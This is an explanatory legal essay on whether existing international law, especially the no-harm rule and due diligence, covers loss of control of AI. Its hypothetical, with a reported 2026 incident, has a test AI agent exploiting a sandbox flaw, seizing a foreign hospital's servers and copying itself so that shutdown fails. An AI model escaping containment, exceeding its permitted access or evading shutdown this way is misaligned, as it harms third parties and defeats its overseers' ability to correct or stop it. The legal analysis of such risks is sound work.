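# Does general international law already cover the risk of losing control of AI?

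## What would it mean for international law to cover loss of control of AI?

International law is the body of obligations that states owe to one another and, in fields such as human rights, to the people under their authority. Loss of control of AI occurs when an AI system acts outside the direction of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Some lawyers hold that existing international law already obliges states to guard against loss of control, and adapts to it well enough to make a new legal category unnecessary (the sufficiency argument). Others hold that loss of control falls outside every existing category, or that the existing categories handle it inadequately (the gap argument). "Cover" can mean several things in this dispute, and a lawyer can prove that international law covers loss of control in one sense without settling whether it does in the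 others.

### Loss of control, and what it is not

Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out long tasks with software tools, inside a sealed computing environment. The agent's assignment is to score well on a test of hacking skill. It finds a flaw in the software that seals the environment, reaches the internet and, to get computing power, takes over servers that a hospital network in another country depends on. The hospitals lose their appointment records for two days. The company's engineers notice within hours, but the agent has copied itself, and for each copy they shut down, another keeps running. Nobody told the agent to leave the environment, take over servers or copy itself, and no government was involved in the test. The host state is the country where the company ran the test.

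Part of this scenario has happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and entered another company's systems, as Kate O'Flaherty (2026) reported in the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. The copying and the hospitals are hypothetical.

Specialists have no agreed definition of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, surveyed the literature and found that writers differ on how capable the system must be and on whether people can get control back. For a lawyer, the question of recovery matters more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts only scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise includes "no clear path to regaining control" in its definition. The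 European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is broader. Its definition, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces, covers humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". If engineers removed the last copy within a week at moderate cost, the hospital case would meet only the European definition. The broader wording suits a legal inquiry better, since a duty of prevention that began only once control could not be regained would be of little use.

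A broad definition of loss of control covers very different events, so Stix and colleagues sort them by severity and by how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. The hospital case probably falls near the line between deviation and bounded loss of control.

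It also matters whose control is at stake. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that control comes in levels and is always relative to someone. The company may have lost control of the agent but still control the accounts that pay for its own servers. The hospitals never controlled the agent, but they have lost control of their records. This is why the definition refers to "the people responsible for it".

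Misuse differs from loss of control. If an engineer had instructed the agent to cripple the hospitals, the agent would have been under human control the whole time. The two can be hard to separate, though, because a person might build or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that such systems should be free of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this possibility separately from the more common worry that a system has acquired goals its makers did not intend. The Singapore Consensus adds that loss of control could follow from a deliberate human decision to release a highly agentic system. Such a case starts with a person's choice and becomes loss of control once that person can no longer call the system back. The legal difference is that misuse involves a person who wanted the harm. Nobody wanted it in the hospital case, so rules that depend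 on intention are hard to apply there.

### Where the rules come from, and whom they bind

No world parliament makes international law. Lawyers usually begin with Article 38 of the *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, the founding text of the United Nations' principal court, which sits in The Hague. The article dates from 1920, when its drafters wrote it for the Court's predecessor, and the International Court of Justice (2019) describes the three items at the head of its list as the primary sources of law in its cases:

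- Treaties, which bind the states that join them.
- Custom, which arises from the general practice of states accepted by them as law. The Peace Palace Library, a law library in The Hague, explains in its research guide that proof of a custom needs both elements: what states do, and their acceptance that the law requires it (*opinio juris*). A habit that states follow out of mere courtesy does not count.
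- General principles of law, such as good faith.

Judicial decisions and the writings of scholars come after these, as "subsidiary means" of finding out what the rules are, and do not make rules themselves. This matters for AI because scholars have written a good deal about loss of control, while courts have had almost no occasion to address it.

General international law is the set of rules that bind all states, whatever treaties they have joined. It consists mostly of custom and general principles. No worldwide treaty deals with loss of control of AI by name, so the claim that the law already covers it has to rest on general international law or on new readings of treaties made for other purposes. Custom is attractive because a state cannot avoid it by declining to sign a treaty. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, published by the United Nations, the International Court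 of Justice said that the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment applies to every state, including those outside the climate treaties. Advisory opinions are not directly enforceable, but *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, by the law firm Hausfeld, ranks them among the most persuasive interpretations of international law.

These rules bind states but hardly bind companies. *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty*, an essay by Dias and Sagoo on the law and security website Just Security, explains that treaties, custom and general principles bind states, individuals must not commit international crimes, and corporations have a "social responsibility" to respect human rights, which is much weaker than a legal duty. In the hospital case, the company has therefore probably broken no rule of international law. It may have broken national law, and the hospitals might sue it. Their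 chances are unclear because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, harms from AI are hard to trace to particular design choices and several firms may share the responsibility. International law applies to the company only through the host state, which can regulate it.

### When a state is responsible

The *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, are the usual source for the conditions of state responsibility. A state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributed to it, meaning that international law treats the conduct as the state's own, and the conduct breaches one of the state's international obligations. A harmful event abroad is therefore not enough by itself to make a state responsible. The basic rule of attribution is that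 the conduct of a state's organs (its ministries, regulators, courts and armed forces) counts as the state's own.

In the hospital case the two conditions pull apart. The agent's intrusion looks like the obvious wrong, but a private company's software carried it out, and international law does not ordinarily attribute private conduct to the state. The neighbouring state's lawyers would do better to leave the intrusion aside and look at the host state's regulators. Did they have rules for tests of this kind? Did anyone check? An omission by a regulator is attributable without difficulty, and Hausfeld reads the climate opinion as confirming that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private actors with due care. If the neighbour also wants compensation, it has a further thing to prove, namely that the state's conduct caused the damage in fact and in law. (Had the host state's own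 army been running the test, attribution would be much easier.)

Whether the regulators' omission is a breach depends on the kind of obligation. An obligation of result requires a state to achieve a specified outcome, while an obligation of conduct requires it to make proper efforts, which it can do even if the harm occurs. Lawyers call the standard for judging those efforts due diligence. The climate treaties contain both kinds of obligation. *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives adopting national policies as an example of a required result, and co-operating on technology that cuts emissions as an example of required conduct. The duty to prevent significant environmental harm is an obligation of conduct. In the climate opinion, the Court repeated from its 2007 judgment on the Genocide Convention that states must "employ all means reasonably available to them",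 and added that a state is not responsible simply because it failed to achieve the desired result.

If host states had an obligation of result to keep AI systems from disrupting hospitals abroad, the two lost days would be enough to establish a breach. Under an obligation of conduct, a breach would depend instead on what the host state knew and what it could reasonably have done. The Court observed that neither type of obligation is inherently more onerous, and that some obligations have features of both.

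### Three claims of rising strength

"The law already covers this" can express any of three claims.

The applicability claim, the most modest, is that existing rules apply to what states do, or fail to do, about AI systems that might escape control. The main argument for it is that international law is mostly technology-neutral. Dias and Sagoo cite the Court's view that the prohibition on the use of force and the law of armed conflict apply to all weapons, whatever technology they use.

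The prevention claim is that those rules require specific preventive acts. To establish it, a lawyer has to name the acts, such as inspecting the test environment or promptly warning the neighbouring state, and show that the rule requires this state to take them at this time.

The sufficiency argument, the strongest of the three, is that the rules are adequate for loss of control, so states need no new legal category.

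Proving the applicability claim does not prove the sufficiency argument, as the hospital case shows. Suppose the host state concedes that it must take reasonable care to keep activities on its territory from harming its neighbours. It can still argue that it took reasonable care, because hardly any government inspects AI tests and nobody foresaw this escape. Even if the neighbour shows that the duty required an inspection that never took place, the hospitals have still lost their records, the host state may refuse to go before a court, and other governments may carry on as before. Whether the law is adequate depends on whether duties of this kind change what states and companies do early enough to matter, and on whether a new category would do better or worse. Legal interpretation cannot answer these questions, because they require predicting and comparing the effects of different rules.

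Climate law offers a parallel. States had negotiated three climate treaties by 2015, and in 2025 the Court held that the customary duty to prevent harm also applies to climate change and that the treaties do not displace it. A general duty can therefore apply to a problem for which states have also written special rules. The parallel supports neither side on AI, because the treaties do not prove that custom alone would have failed.

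The Court also distinguished whether the duty applies from what it requires. It called the standard of care for the climate "stringent", partly because science has put the risk beyond dispute. Experts agree far less about loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites some who think the extreme scenarios are implausible and others who take the possibility of human extinction seriously. The same duty might therefore apply to both risks but require different things.

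Dias and Sagoo firmly hold that international law "already applies" to AI, but they still ask whether the existing framework is sufficient, whether it leaves gaps or needs more detail, and whether a suitable forum exists.

Conversely, a critic who shows that the existing rules are inadequate has not shown that they do not apply.

### Four kinds of gap

"Gap" is just as elastic. It can refer to four different defects, and each has its own remedy.

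| Kind of gap | In the hospital case | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | The host state owed its neighbour nothing in respect of private AI tests | A new obligation |
| An unclear rule | The host state owed reasonable care, but nobody can tell whether that included inspecting the test | A more precise standard, from a court, a treaty or the settled practice of states |
| An unenforced rule | The host state plainly fell short, and nothing happens to it | Political pressure, or a court with jurisdiction |
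| No institution | No body had the task of collecting reports, warning the neighbour or deciding who was right | A new body, or a wider mandate for an existing one |

Strictly speaking, only a missing rule is a gap in the law. Vagueness is harder to classify. What due diligence requires always depends on the circumstances, so some uncertainty is part of the standard, and Dias and Sagoo consider the generality of international law a strength because it lets old rules apply to new technology. But if a duty is so vague that no government could tell in advance whether it was complying, the effect is much the same as having no rule.

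A lack of enforcement and a lack of institutions can each occur without the other. The Paris Agreement has a compliance committee, but according to the climate opinion the committee can neither settle disputes nor provide remedies. An injured state can sometimes act without an institution, through sanctions or through countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the wrongdoer comply. Dias and Sagoo call the enforcement mechanisms of international law in general "notoriously scarce". A defender of the sufficiency argument could grant that point and deny that it reveals anything peculiar to AI.

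### What a "new legal category" could be

For international law to "cover" loss of control of AI could mean at least three things. One is that there is a treaty regime for it, which would be a standing arrangement with its own obligations, meetings of the parties and probably a secretariat. The climate treaties are an example of such a regime.

A rule covering a named class of activity would be narrower. States would define a kind of AI development or testing and then either prohibit it or allow it only under licence. Under a licensing rule, the company in the hypothetical would have needed a licence before it switched the agent on. What the rule covered would depend on the definition. Stix and colleagues quote a bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, under which loss of control includes cases where a system "operates beyond the scope intended by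 human designers or operators". Read literally, that wording could cover ordinary software faults. A treaty that borrowed the stricter wording of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* might not cover the hospital case.

A liability regime would determine who pays after harm occurs, possibly without proof of fault. The hospitals could then recover their losses without showing that the company or the host state had been careless. States have accepted this kind of strict liability for particular hazardous activities, mostly by placing it on private operators through sector-specific treaties and national laws. In the climate opinion, however, the Court found that the principle that polluters should pay for pollution has not gained acceptance as a rule that applies directly between states without a treaty, though it left open that forms of strict liability may be developing. A liability regime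 that made host states pay would therefore most likely need a treaty.

One treaty could combine all three. Several smaller measures would improve the law without creating a new category: a judgment on what reasonable care means for AI tests, agreed guidelines, or a mandate for an existing United Nations body to collect reports of escapes. A government could therefore accept that the law lacks an institution for loss of control, and ask an existing body to take on the work, without seeing a need for a new category.

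## Who argues that existing law is enough, and how does the argument run?

Talita Dias, an international lawyer, wrote or co-wrote several of the texts that come closest to arguing that existing law is enough. Her January 2024 Just Security essay with Sagoo presents international law as the starting point for governing AI. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024), a chapter drafted in 2021 for a handbook on warfare and AI, gives a fuller legal basis. In 2025 Dias applied the reasoning to AI agents for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil-society groups. She did so in a policy brief, *AI Agents & Global Governance*, and in a shorter Just Security post, *Governing AI Agents Globally*.

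None of these texts sets out a formal proof, but together they supply these steps:

1. Most rules of international law are technology-neutral. They govern what states do, whatever tools they use.
2. The rules are general enough for lawyers to adapt them to things that nobody foresaw when states made them.
3. AI is therefore in no legal vacuum, and states already have obligations concerning it.
4. Some of those obligations are positive. A state must take steps to prevent harm, including harm that private parties cause, as well as refrain from causing it.
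5. The positive obligations cover AI agents that malfunction as well as agents that people misuse.
6. A new treaty would take a long time, the technology might overtake it, and negotiators might water down existing standards to reach agreement.
7. A treaty is therefore "not a given", and states should work out what existing law requires before they decide whether to write one.

Dias and Sagoo make the argument's points about neutrality, adaptation and treaties. Coco and Dias contribute the duty to prevent harm, which Dias extends to malfunctioning agents in a 2025 post.

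Dias and Sagoo's conclusion concerns the order in which states should work and who has to make the case for a treaty. To argue that existing law is enough, they would also have to claim that the existing rules prove adequate once lawyers have worked them out. They do not claim this, and they remark near the end that there are for now "more questions than answers".

### An argument about where to start

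Dias and Sagoo were not writing about loss of control. They wrote soon after chatbots became popular, and they mention the idea that AI will surpass human intelligence only in passing, as an "apocalyptic" claim. Their examples of what the law already forbids are interference in elections and malicious cyber operations against critical sectors. In each, one government uses AI against another. Applying the essay to the hospital case, where no government used AI, means extending its argument.

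They also qualify their position. They accept that some international rules concern a specific technology, such as radio broadcasting. The rest, they say, can "likely" be adapted to AI, provided that lawyers understand what is unusual about it, such as its speed and scale. Lawyers call reading an old rule to cover new facts "evolutionary interpretation". They don't rule out new institutions either, and suggest that states wanting one for AI look at the bodies that deal with climate change and civil aviation.

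Dias and Sagoo defend without reservation only one of the three claims that "the law already covers this" can express, namely that existing law applies. On prevention, they say only that standards of due diligence "may inform" what others can expect of states and companies, and they leave open whether existing law is sufficient.

Coco and Dias go further and defend the prevention claim. They argue that international law, and not only ethics, requires states to take care over the design, development and deployment of AI, including through impact assessments, testing, continued oversight and regulation. They also come closer to addressing loss of control, noting that the human supervisor of an autonomous weapon may have too little time, or understand the situation too poorly, to regain control of it. But they acknowledge the "undeniable imperfections" of international law and claim only that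 it is "not blind" to these risks, which is a weaker claim than calling it adequate.

### Dias on AI agents

By 2025 Dias was writing about systems much more like the one in the hospital case. In her post on AI agents, she lists loss of control among the new risks that agents may create, along with self-preservation and errors that cascade from one system to another. She also responds to a rival proposal from more than 300 experts and 90 organisations, who had called on governments to agree international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. She argues that nobody should overlook the tools states already have.

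Those tools include prohibitions on using agents to undermine another state's sovereignty or to interfere coercively in its affairs. For loss of control, the more useful tool is the duty of care that a state owes when it allows people to develop and deploy agents on its territory. Dias describes it as a duty to seek to prevent or mitigate harm to other states, and to companies and individuals in other jurisdictions. It applies whether an agent has malfunctioned or been misused. This is the clearest statement in any of these texts that the law covers a case like the hospitals', though Dias qualifies it with "arguably".

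She then concedes three weaknesses.

The first is attribution. An AI agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state. This weakens her argument only slightly, because the regulators' own failure to act is still attributable to the state.

Foreseeability is a more serious problem. Dias writes that states are usually responsible for harms they could foresee, and that an agent's actions may be unpredictable. The Partnership on AI calls agents "difficult to predict or control" in its summary of her brief, so the problem affects agents in general, not just a few rare cases. It also affects the prevention claim, since a state can hardly breach a duty of care over an escape it could not have foreseen.

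She points out that there is no central enforcement mechanism and that geopolitical divisions often prevent the UN Security Council from compelling states to comply. Any responsibility that does arise therefore depends on states and their domestic legal systems. The Partnership on AI also identifies unclear liability and conflicting national frameworks as gaps.

In 2024 Dias and Sagoo called an AI treaty "not a given", and in 2025 Dias used the same phrase about international accountability for the harm that agents do. Even so, she does not ask for a treaty but recommends a UN Special Rapporteur (an independent expert with a mandate to investigate and report) on AI and human rights, more research, and better use of two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. She concludes that the world already has "many of the legal, normative, and institutional tools" it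 needs. She defends the applicability claim firmly but hedges the prevention claim, and by saying "many" rather than "all" she leans towards sufficiency without claiming it.

### What the Court said about nuclear weapons

Proponents of technology neutrality usually cite the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The UN General Assembly had asked the Court in December 1994 whether international law ever permits the threat or use of such weapons. Twenty-eight states submitted written statements, and 22 argued before the Court in person.

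The Court had to decide whether the law of armed conflict covered nuclear weapons at all. Most of that law was older than the bomb, and the conferences that revised it in 1949 and the 1970s had not dealt with nuclear weapons specifically. The Court held that the law applied to all weapons, past, present and future, including nuclear ones. It thought that exempting a weapon because it was new would be incompatible with the law's humanitarian purpose. The UN Charter's provisions on force also covered nuclear weapons, because they mention no particular weapon and so govern any use of force.

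Technology neutrality in this sense means that a rule still applies when someone invents a new way of doing what it forbids. Few lawyers would dispute this, and Coco and Dias write that nobody has seriously questioned whether international law applies to AI.

The opinion gives less support to the argument that existing law is enough because it applies. The judges agreed unanimously that any use of nuclear weapons would have to comply with the law of armed conflict. But they split seven to seven on what conclusion to draw from this, and the President's casting vote decided it. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, the Court found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law. Given the current state of international law and the facts before it, however, the Court could not say definitively whether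 use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with the survival of a state at stake.

### From weapons to systems that nobody directs

A nuclear weapon has an owner, and somebody orders its use, so the Court had no reason to consider a weapon that acted against the wishes of everyone responsible for it. Extending a rule that applies to all weapons to systems that nobody directs takes a further argument, and whether that argument works depends on the rule.

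The prohibition on the use of force governs what states do to one another, and it applies whether a state attacks hospitals with missiles or with software. But in the hospital case, the company's agent took over the servers on its own. No state used force, so the prohibition does not cover the case even though it applies to any weapon.

One response is to go back to the last human decision. Plenty of weapons already act when nobody is watching. Coco and Dias compare autonomous weapons with anti-personnel mines, whose behaviour is predictable in general while the particular victim is not, and nobody thinks that a mine is outside the law because the soldier who laid it has gone home. Verfassungsblog (2024) reports a version of this approach by the legal scholar Bérénice Boutin. She would attribute a military system's conduct to the state, through the commander's decision to deploy it, in three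 situations:

- Humans directly control the system.
- The system acts autonomously within a defined mandate, and humans can override it.
- The system merely assists human decisions.

Loss of control fits none of these well, because the system has left its mandate or the override has stopped working. The Verfassungsblog post criticises Boutin's reliance on causation but accepts that responsibility might rest on the human acts of deploying and using the system. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* also considers a state's earlier failure to ensure, when developing or acquiring a system, that it complies with the law. That basis for responsibility would help even if nobody could stop the system later. But all of this concerns armed forces and their own equipment. In the hospital case, a private company deployed the agent, so tracing the harm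 back to the decision to deploy leads to the company, not the host state.

Intention is a separate difficulty. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) describes a shift in the law on the use of force from a state's intentions to the effects of its conduct. On this account, AI reinforces the shift because opaque and autonomous systems make mental states hard or impossible to establish. If that is right, it matters less that nobody meant to harm the hospitals, but a test based on effects still requires that a state's conduct produced them.

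A duty to prevent harm avoids most of these difficulties. It concerns how the host state dealt with a danger on its territory, whether or not the agent was obeying the company. Coco and Dias say that duties of this kind apply regardless of who causes the harm, and they list environmental and health hazards alongside military and cyber ones. They had earlier written about states' duties of care in the Covid-19 pandemic. A virus is a better comparison for loss of control than a bomb, because nobody directs it. In the 1996 opinion, the Court also recognised that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction and control respect the environment of other states. That passage fits the argument better than the famous ones about weapons.

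This also partly answers *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* (Lee 2026). Lee Jae-min, who teaches law at Seoul National University, observes that regulators have generally fitted AI into existing legal frameworks by treating it as a tool, with humans making the final decisions and bearing the responsibility. He writes that this keeps accountability fairly simple, but works only as long as AI stays within the limits that humans set. He is right about rules that assign responsibility through a human decision to act. But a duty to prevent harm, like a duty to contain an epidemic, does not depend on the source of the harm obeying humans. Loss of control still matters under such a duty, because a state can be at fault only for failing to take precautions that were available to it, and fewer are available against a system that nobody can reliably stop.

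So the premise of technology neutrality is correct, but it supports less than the list of steps suggests. Rules about preventing harm still apply when control of an AI is lost, whereas rules about using force apply only if a state has used force, which is not the case when a private system escapes.

### What states have said

Governments have often affirmed that international law applies to AI. Coco and Dias report that in 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately, agreed that international law governs lethal autonomous weapons. In its first resolution devoted to AI, adopted without a vote in March 2024, the UN General Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. A December 2024 resolution on military AI affirmed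 that, throughout the life cycle of military AI systems, international law applies to the matters it governs. That wording is almost circular and leaves each government free to decide what those matters are.

Other texts are broader still. Digital Watch's *Advancing global digital cooperation and AI innovation across the UN system* says the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement that UN members adopted in 2024, calls for stronger legal and policy frameworks that uphold international law. When the General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue, it listed "robust human oversight" of AI systems in a manner that complies with international law as one of the topics. Of these statements, this one comes closest to addressing loss of control, but it only sets a topic for discussion and imposes no duty.

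National positions are more specific, though they concern cyberspace. Between 2019 and 2020, Finland, France and the Netherlands each described due diligence as both a principle and an obligation for states' use of information and communications technologies. Dias argues that the UN's voluntary norms in this field apply to AI agents that act online, because such agents are part of the same technological environment. The same reasoning would extend the three governments' legal positions to the hospital case, but this is a lawyer's inference, and none of the three governments made it in those documents.

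These statements are good evidence that states accept that existing law applies, but weak evidence of any particular customary duty of prevention, because a government can agree that the law applies without accepting that it must inspect a private laboratory. None of the statements deals with a private system that is no longer under anyone's direction.

Governments that affirm the existing law have not always been content with it. A UN human rights expert raised autonomous weapons in 2013, and states that agree on the applicable law have since tried to negotiate a binding treaty on them. Goldberg discusses a recent setback to that effort with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. Those who argue that existing law is enough can cite the setback as proof that treaties are hard to get, but their opponents can reply that states would hardly have spent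 years on the attempt if they had thought the existing rules were enough.

In September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, initiated a declaration on control of AI, which the Netherlands joined. According to 72news.ru's *ЕК и 20 стран приняли декларацию о контроле над ИИ*, a Russian regional news report, the signatories proposed that UN members consider an international institute to set standards and exercise oversight. Finland and the Netherlands, two of the three governments that had described due diligence as an obligation in cyberspace, therefore also supported considering a new body for AI.

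### Accepting the law and wanting more

International lawyers can accept that existing rules apply, and even that they require preventive acts, while still calling for further legal work. Harold Hongju Koh, a Yale professor and former legal adviser to the US State Department, wrote *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* with Beatrice Walton in September 2026, after leaders of AI companies had issued public warnings. Its published summary is a single sentence, to the effect that the warnings demand "urgent international legal efforts to regulate artificial intelligence". That call is hard to reconcile with the view that existing rules are enough, so Koh and Walton should not be counted among the defenders of that view. The call does not commit them to the gap argument either, because "legal efforts" might mean clarifying old rules as well as making new ones.

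Koh has supported both applying existing law and writing a new treaty. In an earlier talk reported by Harvard Law School, he said that international law could help to protect people from abuses involving AI, but that states first needed to agree on common principles. He described the Oxford Process, a group of international lawyers who issue statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations, each with more than a hundred signatures, and who plan to take up AI. He argued that governments tend to accept legal norms that others have firmly declared, because "you can't beat something with nothing". He also suggested a treaty on autonomous weapons, modelled on the ban on anti-personnel mines, with a "last clear chance" principle under which the person who gave final approval for an action could be held to account for the results. That principle would suit a weapon that fires on a commander's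 approval, but in the hospital case nobody approved what the agent did.

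## What do the no-harm rule and due diligence require of a state?

The no-harm rule is the customary duty of a state to prevent activities under its jurisdiction from causing significant harm to other states. Due diligence is the standard for judging the state's efforts. Arbitrators and judges developed most of the duty's content in disputes about a smelter, a minefield, two pulp mills and a road. In 2001 the International Law Commission set out the duty in detailed articles.

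### From a smelter to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, a private company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide across the border into Washington State, where it damaged crops and trees. Canada and the United States took the dispute to an arbitral tribunal, which in 1938 awarded the United States $78,000 for damage done since 1932. In its final award, in 1941, the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, provided that clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. It also imposed permanent emission controls on the smelter.

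The tribunal held that Canada itself had a duty "to see to it" that the smelter's conduct met Canada's own obligations. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) cite that passage to support requiring government permission for such activities. But the fumes had been doing visible damage for years, so the tribunal did not have to decide what a state owes its neighbours when harm is only a possibility.

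In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines that it must have known were in its waters. Two British destroyers struck the mines in October 1946, and more than forty sailors died. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it concluded from Albania's close watch on the channel that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge. It held that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Control of territory did not by itself prove knowledge, but the Court let the United Kingdom rely on circumstantial evidence because a victim can hardly collect direct proof inside another country. A government that suspected a foreign AI laboratory of concealing an AI system's escape would have the same difficulty getting direct proof.

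Coco and Dias treat the *Corfu Channel* principle and the no-harm rule as separate duties. The *Corfu Channel* principle applies only if a state knew or should have known of an act contrary to another state's rights. The no-harm rule requires no such act and also covers lawful activities. A risk of harm is enough to trigger it, but the harm must be significant. The no-harm rule is more useful for AI because developing a powerful model is normally lawful and the danger may become known before anything has gone wrong.

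The Court dealt with risk directly in *Pulp Mills* (2010). Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills and a port terminal on the river it shares with Argentina without first going through the joint commission set up by the two countries' 1975 treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, describes this as the first case in which the Court treated due diligence and co-operation as parts of the duty to prevent transboundary harm. (Pemmaraju was the International Law Commission's special rapporteur for the 2001 articles.) The Court found that Uruguay had broken its procedural obligations to inform and negotiate, and considered a declaration of that breach a sufficient remedy. It found no breach of the substantive obligations to protect the river.

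Two general statements in the judgment remain relevant beyond the dispute. The first is that due diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules and enforce them vigilantly against both private and public operators. The second is that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment before an industrial project that risks significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource.

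How much care a state must take depends on how dangerous the activity is. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised on what a state owes when it sponsors a private company to explore or mine the deep seabed. The state does not have to guarantee that the company will behave, but it must "do its utmost", the phrase behind the title of Columbia Law School's *Doing the utmost* (2025). The Chamber said that riskier activities call for a stricter standard. Mining is riskier than exploration, which is riskier than prospecting, so a state that supervised all three in the same way would probably supervise mining too loosely. The Chamber added that the standard can change as knowledge improves.

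In 2015 the Court held, in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, that a state must first find out whether a planned activity carries a risk of significant transboundary harm. If it does, the state must carry out a full impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the other state where that is necessary to work out preventive measures. The Court found that Nicaragua's dredging of the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua, carried no such risk and so required no assessment. Costa Rica's long road beside the river did carry that risk, and Costa Rica had broken the law by building it without an assessment, even though Nicaragua could not prove that the road had caused significant harm. The Court also said that the principle behind its remarks in *Pulp Mills* applies to proposed activities generally, not just industrial projects.

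The climate opinion of July 2025 contains the Court's fullest account of due diligence. Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, identifies seven elements in it:

- a national system of laws, procedures and enforcement, with enough vigilance to make it work;
- scientific and technological information, which the state must "actively pursue";
- relevant international rules and standards;
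- the state's own capabilities, although a less well-placed state must still use all the means it has;
- precaution where the science is uncertain;
- impact assessment;
- notification and consultation.

The standard of due diligence becomes more demanding as the harm becomes more probable and more serious. This method of setting the standard by the risk also applies to AI, although the Court's description of the climate standard as "stringent" does not automatically apply. States must also seek information about the risk, so a government that has never asked what its AI developers are finding in their tests cannot use its ignorance as an excuse.

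The Court also held that a state's obligations depend on an objective assessment, which leaves the government little room to judge its own diligence. But, as Columbia Law School points out, the Court treats due diligence as the standard for performing other duties, not as a separate obligation. A lawyer who accuses a state of failing to show due diligence over AI therefore has to identify the underlying duty, such as the no-harm rule.

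### Why nobody has to attribute the system's acts to the state

None of these disputes depended on treating a private party's conduct as the state's own. A private company ran the Trail smelter. The Court held Albania responsible without knowing who had laid the mines, because Albania had known of them and given no warning.

The climate opinion explicitly applies this reasoning to states that fail to regulate private emissions. Columbia Law School explains that the private conduct doesn't need to be attributed to the state, because the state is responsible for its own conduct as a regulator.

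By the same reasoning, a neighbouring state would have to show that the host state knew or should have known of the danger and failed to take available measures. It would not need to show that the system was an agent of the government, or even of the company. This avoids one of the most awkward questions about loss of control, which is whose act it is when a system does something nobody told it to do.

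In 1986, a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel polluted the Rhine. According to the International Law Commission, the Swiss government acknowledged responsibility for a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry. That responsibility did not depend on Sandoz being an organ of the Swiss state.

### What the 2001 articles say

The Commission's articles on prevention are separate from its articles on state responsibility. The prevention articles say what a state should do beforehand.

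Under Article 1, the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on the prevention of transboundary harm cover activities that international law does not prohibit and that take place in a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. The activity must involve a risk of causing significant harm in another state through its physical consequences. The requirement of physical consequences excludes harm that one country's monetary or economic policy does to another. The Commission decided against annexing a list of hazardous activities, partly because changing technology would soon make it out of date, so the articles can apply to AI without naming it.

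If an activity takes place in a state's territory, that is conclusive evidence that the state has jurisdiction over it. If a developer has its headquarters in one country and its servers in another, more than one state may have jurisdiction over the activity. The International Law Commission expects these states to comply with their obligations individually and, where appropriate, jointly.

Article 2, which defines risk, is the article that best fits the more extreme fears about AI. Risk means the combined effect of the probability of an accident and the damage it would do. The definition covers a spectrum from a high probability of significant harm to a low probability of disastrous harm, but it excludes a very low probability of merely significant harm. The Commission gave no figures, so lawyers could argue about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe counts as "low" or is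 too low to be covered. "Significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real detrimental effect on something like health, industry or property, and that effect must be measurable by an objective standard. Hospitals that lose their appointment records for two days would probably meet that test.

Whether an activity carries a risk depends on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, not on the operator's own opinion. An activity can also become risky after it has started. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous, and adds that new scientific knowledge may reveal an existing weakness. The second case is more familiar in AI, where developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

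Under article 3, the host state (which the Commission calls the "State of origin") must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least to minimise the risk. It does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences, but it must continually take steps to identify which activities are dangerous. The Commission describes the required care as that of a "good Government", one with a legal system and enough resources to control and monitor the activity. It expects more care from rich and well-administered states, and much more where an activity is "ultrahazardous", meaning that disaster is unlikely but would be grave.

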